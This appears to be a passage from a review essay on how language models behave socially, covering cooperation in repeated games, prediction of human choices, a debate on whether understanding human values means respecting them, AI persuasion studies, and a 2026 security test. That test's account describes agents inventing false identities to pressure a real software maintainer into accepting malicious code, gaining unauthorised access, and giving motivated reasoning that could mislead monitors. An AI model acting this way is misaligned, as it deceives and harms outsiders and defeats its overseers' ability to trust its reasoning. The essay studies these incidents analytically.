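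When the models could see no earlier rounds of the public goods game, they contributed almost nothing. Most cooperated much more when they could see two. Seeing more than two rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it could see two rounds and 21 per cent when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or higher.

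A single defection remains in a long record for many rounds, and each retaliation adds another. The researchers tested whether the record's content or only its length caused the decline by replacing it with an invented cooperative record of the same length. Cooperation largely recovered, so the content mattered. Telling the models to choose without explicit reasoning also often reduced the decline, so in some settings reasoning apparently makes a model more likely to keep retaliating for past defections.

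Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on explanations that looked ahead to future rounds. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points across the four games, three of which were not in the training data. They take this as evidence that thinking ahead protects cooperation. But 98 per cent of the training explanations ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned mainly to cooperate.

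*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, then tested which stage of training makes models sensitive to long records. In seven families of small open models, it compared the base model, a version trained on example answers, and a final version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each played 200 rounds. Increasing the visible history from two rounds to 40 reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 in the versions trained on examples and 11 in the final versions. Most of the change therefore came from training on example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards.

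The final versions were about 9 points more likely than those trained only on examples to contribute in a one-off public goods game, but this difference disappeared in repeated play. A test with a single decision can therefore mislead readers about how a model will behave over repeated interactions.

The base models cooperated more than the post-trained models in these repeated games, which counts against Li and Shirado's suggestion that training on human feedback makes models generous by default. But the extra cooperation may have come partly from insensitivity to the payoffs rather than goodwill, because the base models' cooperation hardly depended on what it achieved. In a prisoner's dilemma where giving helped two other players, they gave about 54 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, whether the total benefit was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times. In the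 public goods game, the post-trained models' contributions fell by about 10 points over the range tested as contributing became more expensive, compared with 3 points for the base models.

The post-trained models did not simply calculate their own advantage either. In the final round of a public goods game, holding back earns a player more whatever happened before. Yet when the prompt said the round was final, showing the models records of earlier rounds still reduced their contributions by 12 to 16 points on average, though the effect varied widely between model families. As people often do, they may have treated past meanness as a reason to withhold help even when punishment could no longer improve anyone's behaviour.

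### Reputation and facial expressions

De Melo and colleagues had models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner described as cooperative, competitive or unknown. The partner played either a generous or an exploitative strategy and displayed a facial expression after each round. A cooperative partner looked happy after both players had cooperated and regretful after taking advantage of the model. A competitive partner did the reverse.

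Like people, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated more with partners who had good reputations, played generously or showed cooperative emotions. GPT-4o relied much more on reputation than the other two, which were better at revising their initial assessment when the partner's behaviour contradicted it. The partner's strategy accounted for far more of the variation in the models' choices than in people's, probably in part because repeated runs of one model differ less than different people do.

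The newer reasoning models relied more on strategy and reputation, and responded to emotion more selectively. De Melo and colleagues interpret this as the models giving priority to stronger evidence rather than losing social sensitivity. That is plausible, since a partner's record over several rounds usually predicts their behavior better than a smile does. Like the models Affonso tested, these models differed from one another in the last round, with some continuing to cooperate and others systematically defecting.

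### Predicting what people do

A model can predict cooperation well without cooperating itself. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of open models predict people's choices in games. Each pair had a base model and a post-trained one from the same developer. The researchers gave both models the rules of a game that a real person had played and its history up to that person's decision. They measured the probability each model gave to choices such as "accept" and "reject", and the better predictor was the model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's real choices.

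| Human decisions | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion over several rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation over several rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game | 81 | 13 |
| One-off games with two options each | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Across the first four rows, base models won 213 times and post-trained models won 22 times. The researchers discarded pairs in which both models predicted badly or gave too little probability to the available choices. Explicitly asking the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the post-trained ones. Base models still did better when both models received the same kind of prompt, so format alone didn't explain the difference.

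The pattern changed within games too. In the first round of bargaining, before the players had any history, the post-trained model won 61 comparisons and the base model 32. From the second round on, the base model won 82 and the post-trained model 4. Suppose a seller has made two insulting offers and then makes a slightly better one. A buyer who only wants to make money should accept if the deal leaves her better off, but a real buyer may reject it out of annoyance or to show the seller that she can't be pushed around. Base models seem to be better at predicting this sort of behaviour, which they presumably learned from text about people who bargain, bluff and take revenge.

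Shapira and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing descriptive models, which capture what people do, from normative ones, which capture what people should do. In their account, raters reward fair and cooperative answers, and post-training then narrows the range of a model's answers, as it did with survey answers in Sorensen, Newman and colleagues' study. The post-trained models' success with one-off games and lotteries suggests that they had not simply lost their knowledge of people.

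However, "normative" here can mean either what game theory prescribes or what human raters approve of. In the one-off games, post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, that means defecting, which a rater who rewards cooperation would not favour. The results show that post-training moved predictions towards textbook game theory in simple games, but not that raters' approval of kindness caused the errors in longer ones.

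In three of the repeated games, the people were playing against language models with human-sounding names such as Alice, and nobody had told them their opponents were models. Their decisions were real, but they were responding to a machine's offers and arguments, and people might bargain differently with one another.

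## Whether understanding human values leads a system to respect them

The base models in Shapira and colleagues' study could predict that an annoyed buyer would turn down a profitable deal, presumably without feeling annoyed themselves. Long before chatbots, some writers on AI argued that a similar gap could be dangerous, because a machine could know exactly what people value and still pursue something else.

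### Wishes that leave things out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, illustrated the worry with a machine that grants wishes. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be far from its centre. The machine grants the wish by throwing her out of the building, but you also wanted her unhurt. A safe wish would have to contain all of the many judgements you would make about how the rescue might go.

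His colleague Nate Soares made a similar point in a 2017 talk about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse has a magic broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares argued that this happened because the broom's objective left out the other things Mickey cared about.

The concern in these stories is that an advanced machine could understand what people want and still not do it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system that is given the goal of making people happy and puts electrodes in their brains. He said the system might well realise that its programmers had not meant this, but its goal would be what they had written, not what they had meant. He added that the programmers could not wait to correct the goal until the system was clever enough to understand them, because by then it would have reason to protect the goal it already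 had. Soares likewise warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. MIRI's researchers compared this to people who use contraception, who can know that sex evolved for reproduction and still not want children.

The worry was therefore that it would be hard to specify what people value, and also hard to make a system pursue whatever goals it was given. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected a superhuman system to understand people very well, but they did not foresee how well much weaker systems would. One member of the MIRI group later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early.

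### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made the first part of the problem look much easier. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To aim a powerful optimiser safely, its designers would need a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is.
2. MIRI's researchers expected such a function to be hard to obtain, mainly because human values are complex.
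3. GPT-4 can already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and it usually does what people mean rather than what they literally say.
4. Designers will therefore soon have an adequate function, which they can consult by asking a question.
5. So specifying human values is easier than MIRI expected, and its researchers should be somewhat more optimistic.

Barnett distinguished the function in the first step from understanding alone. A system that understood human values perfectly might lie about them or say nothing, whereas GPT-4 gives answers that people can read and use. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment as a whole was easy. He also accepted that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to lack an understanding of people.

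Later evidence only partly supports the third step. In the studies of everyday norms, models predicted Americans' views well but poorly predicted how views differ between societies, so a function of this kind would represent some "ordinary people" much better than others.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting something into a system's preferences rather than its predictions, and that the complexity of human values matters because it makes this harder and more dangerous. In his view, accurate predictions help with this no more than smooth ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine.

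Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, questioned how useful Barnett's function would be. He agreed that a program can now include a very short instruction to ask GPT-4 what is good. But he argued that "phone a random number and ask whoever answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks the telephone solved part of the alignment problem. He wanted to hear how GPT-4 would help in practice. One suggestion was to make systems reason in ordinary language so that people can read their plans.

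Soares thought the hard part of specifying values was finding a goal that stays good when a powerful system pursues it as far as it can. He argued that good answers to everyday moral questions, such as calling an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, do not provide such a goal. He thought people could not state one directly either, but that sufficiently careful people might specify it indirectly, for example by telling a system to work out what they would want after long reflection. He expected worse results from telling it to follow GPT's imitation of human reflection, because small errors in the imitation could grow into large differences in the outcome.

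Barnett answered that this raised the standard. Yudkowsky's essay about the burning building had described the judgements *you* would make, which are presumably all in your own brain. If ordinary people can work out what is worth pursuing, perhaps by deliberating together, a model that nearly matches their judgement should come close to working it out too.

### Two meanings of "human values"

Much of this exchange was about who had said what before 2018, which matters little now. The more lasting disagreement arises because "human values" can mean two things. Barnett's evidence concerns the judgements people make about outcomes they can easily picture, such as whether the mother leaves the building unhurt. Soares was asking for whatever would still be worth having if a very powerful system pursued it to the limit.

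Suppose a model scores plans for staffing a hospital ward. Its scores match a sensible nurse's judgement for nearly all of them, but one plan in a thousand is disastrous and scores higher than any good plan. A manager who compares ten plans has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a disastrous one. A program that searches a million plans will find about a thousand disastrous ones and choose one of them. The same model is therefore good enough for the manager but useless for the program.

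Barnett is therefore right about a system that does ordinary tasks and considers a modest number of options. Soares's objection applies if somebody builds a system that searches very widely for whatever scores highest. GPT-4's good judgement does not show whether anyone will build such a system, or whether training on scores produces one by accident. Both men also wrote as if there were one function to find, but people disagree about the nurse's promotion, and as Carlsmith argued, respecting others involves more than ranking outcomes.

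Soares made one prediction that researchers could test with a vintage model. He did not expect the next generation of models, if trained only on pre-1990 text, to come up with the indirect solution when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He considered this only a partial test of the ability he had in mind. A failure by a model as small as talkie would also mean little, since it might just be bad at philosophy.

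The participants also disagreed about whether models care about people's preferences. One asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own, since predicting a helpful answer and giving one are almost the same act for a chatbot. Another thought that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and that the danger was that this might not hold in far more powerful systems under more pressure. If caring comes in degrees, how a model acts when a goal conflicts with someone's interests is relevant evidence, although models' behaviour in economic games varied too much to settle the matter.

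### Persuading people of whatever the prompt asks

Persuasion is a social ability that can serve almost any goal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each effect against a control group who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

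| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but this did not significantly improve their results.

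Much of the AI's advantage came from the speed and length of its replies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. How persuasive each group was correlated closely with the number of checkable claims it made per conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the restricted one about 12. But going by the study's figures, the coached debaters made fewer than five and still matched the restricted AI, so the number of claims can't fully explain the differences in persuasiveness.

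In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend might be more persuasive than either a stranger or the AI.

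The study is better evidence of skill at presenting a case than of sensitivity to the other person. Slowing the AI down reduced people's ratings of its arguments much more than their sense that it had understood them. The researchers decided what each model would argue for, so the skill did not depend on having a good cause. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The skill that raised money for children would probably work for a dishonest campaign too.

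### False identities in a security test

In the persuasion study, people told the models whom to persuade and of what. But in July 2026, AI agents tried to influence real people whom nobody had asked them to contact. The agents were attempting a computer-security challenge on a simulated network, set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. It created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

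AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model available only to selected partners, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions.

The agent apparently understood several things about how people think. It acted as though a reviewer would be more likely to trust a proposal that other people seemed to support. When someone challenged it in public, it tried to make its earlier activity look harmless, which requires some idea of what a suspicious person will think. This understanding did not stop it from trying to deceive people to complete its task, though nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. Its understanding was also limited, since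 the agent did not fool the maintainer.

The conditions were unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. But switching off those safeguards does not give a model a reason to deceive a stranger, and the agents still decided to do so.

### What the model said when asked

Three months later, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

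This is the closest any of the evidence comes to showing a model that knows an action is harmful and does it anyway. The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* explains that the researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. However, this means the answers and the attacks could come from different continuations of the same situation. GPT-5 often failed to use a fact about what a character knew until the prompt stated it, and Mythos 5 might similarly not have considered the harm until somebody asked.

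A further experiment counts against this explanation. The researchers edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked just as often. It may not have believed the summary, and the targets in these copies really were simulated, so its conclusion was true even when its reasons were poor. But its mistakes were one-sided. According to The Indian Express, it never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real, and AISI called this pattern "motivated reasoning". An unbiased model should sometimes make that mistake too.

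If so, the suggestion that people could supervise AI by reading its reasoning is less reassuring. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, and they advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning includes a claim that the situation is a simulation.

### Conduct in ordinary conversations

Security tests with the safeguards off are a tiny and unusual part of what models do. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied everyday use of Claude. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on judgement than on facts. Another Claude model then listed the values each answer expressed. For instance, if a user complained that her job did not suit her and Claude suggested reshaping it, the answer might count as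 valuing "personal agency".

The study found that the assistant drew on 3,307 different values. The most common were practical ones such as "helpfulness", "professionalism" and "transparency". Others depended on the subject. For example, "healthy boundaries" was typical of relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" was typical of answers about controversial events. This variety is some evidence against the fear that training a model on scores leaves it with only one consideration.

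Claude supported the values that users expressed in about 43 per cent of the conversations and resisted them in 5.4 per cent. In most of the rest, users expressed no clear values. Strong resistance occurred in 3 per cent of the conversations, typically when users wanted harmful or unethical content, and was most closely associated with values such as "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism". These refusals are more informative than the supportive answers because Claude could not both agree with the user and avoid harm, and it avoided harm.

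However, the study does not show how often Claude should have refused and did not. Undesirable values such as "dominance" and "amorality" each appeared in fewer than 0.16 per cent of conversations, and some of these cases led the researchers to possible attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. To protect privacy, the researchers left out features that appeared in only one or a few conversations, so the method would miss rare, serious lapses like those AISI found. A Claude model judging Claude may also label its responses as helpful too readily, though human reviewers agreed with the model's labels in 98.8 per cent of the cases they checked.

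A deeper problem with treating good conversations as evidence of caring is that a system could give fair advice by only predicting what a fair adviser would say. If Claude advises the nurse to hear her manager's reasons before she complains, the advice expresses fairness, but Claude gives up nothing by offering it. Huang and colleagues accept that conversations alone cannot fully determine a model's underlying values. Mythos 5's conduct is a harder test because it had a difficult task to finish and a maintainer in the way. The Claude models in the 2025 study were also older, and they were chatting rather than working alone for hours.

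Later searches suggest that serious lapses are rare even in more demanding work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from sources such as the company's tests and training environments. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and no others as serious. It did not cover AISI's test, and it relied partly on Claude to review the transcripts. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

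### Ignorance, indifference and poor instructions

When an agent harms or tries to deceive someone, it may not have realised that a real person was involved, or it may have realised this and given it no weight. Or its instructions may have been so misleading or incomplete that a well-meaning agent could have done the same. A record of what the agent did is usually consistent with all three explanations.

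The four incidents at Anthropic show how hard it can be to tell whether a model disregards human values or has misunderstood its situation. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. An agent that believed its instructions had good reason to think it was attacking nobody. A more careful agent might have noticed that the systems looked real, but an agent could miss this and still care about whether it harmed anyone.

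Poor instructions also contributed to the agents' behavior in AISI's test. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended limits. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve it within those limits. AISI says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

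Giving several models the same instructions is one way to measure how much the instructions influence behaviour. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted the test from a point in the original run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent, so the situation alone did not make the attack inevitable. But the replays began from work that Mythos 5 had already done, which may have suited its habits. Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar problems in models from other developers. The comparison cannot show whether the more restrained models cared about the maintainer or had learned to avoid anything that resembles a cyberattack.

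Researchers could learn more by changing one thing at a time. If clear proof that the maintainer was real stopped the attacks, the most likely explanation would be that the agent hadn't known this. If a plain instruction to leave outsiders alone stopped them, the original instructions would be more to blame. Even then, most people would expect a human contractor to know without being told that he should not invent people to deceive a stranger. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given". An agent that respected only those limits would be safe only to the extent that someone had thought to list what it must not do.
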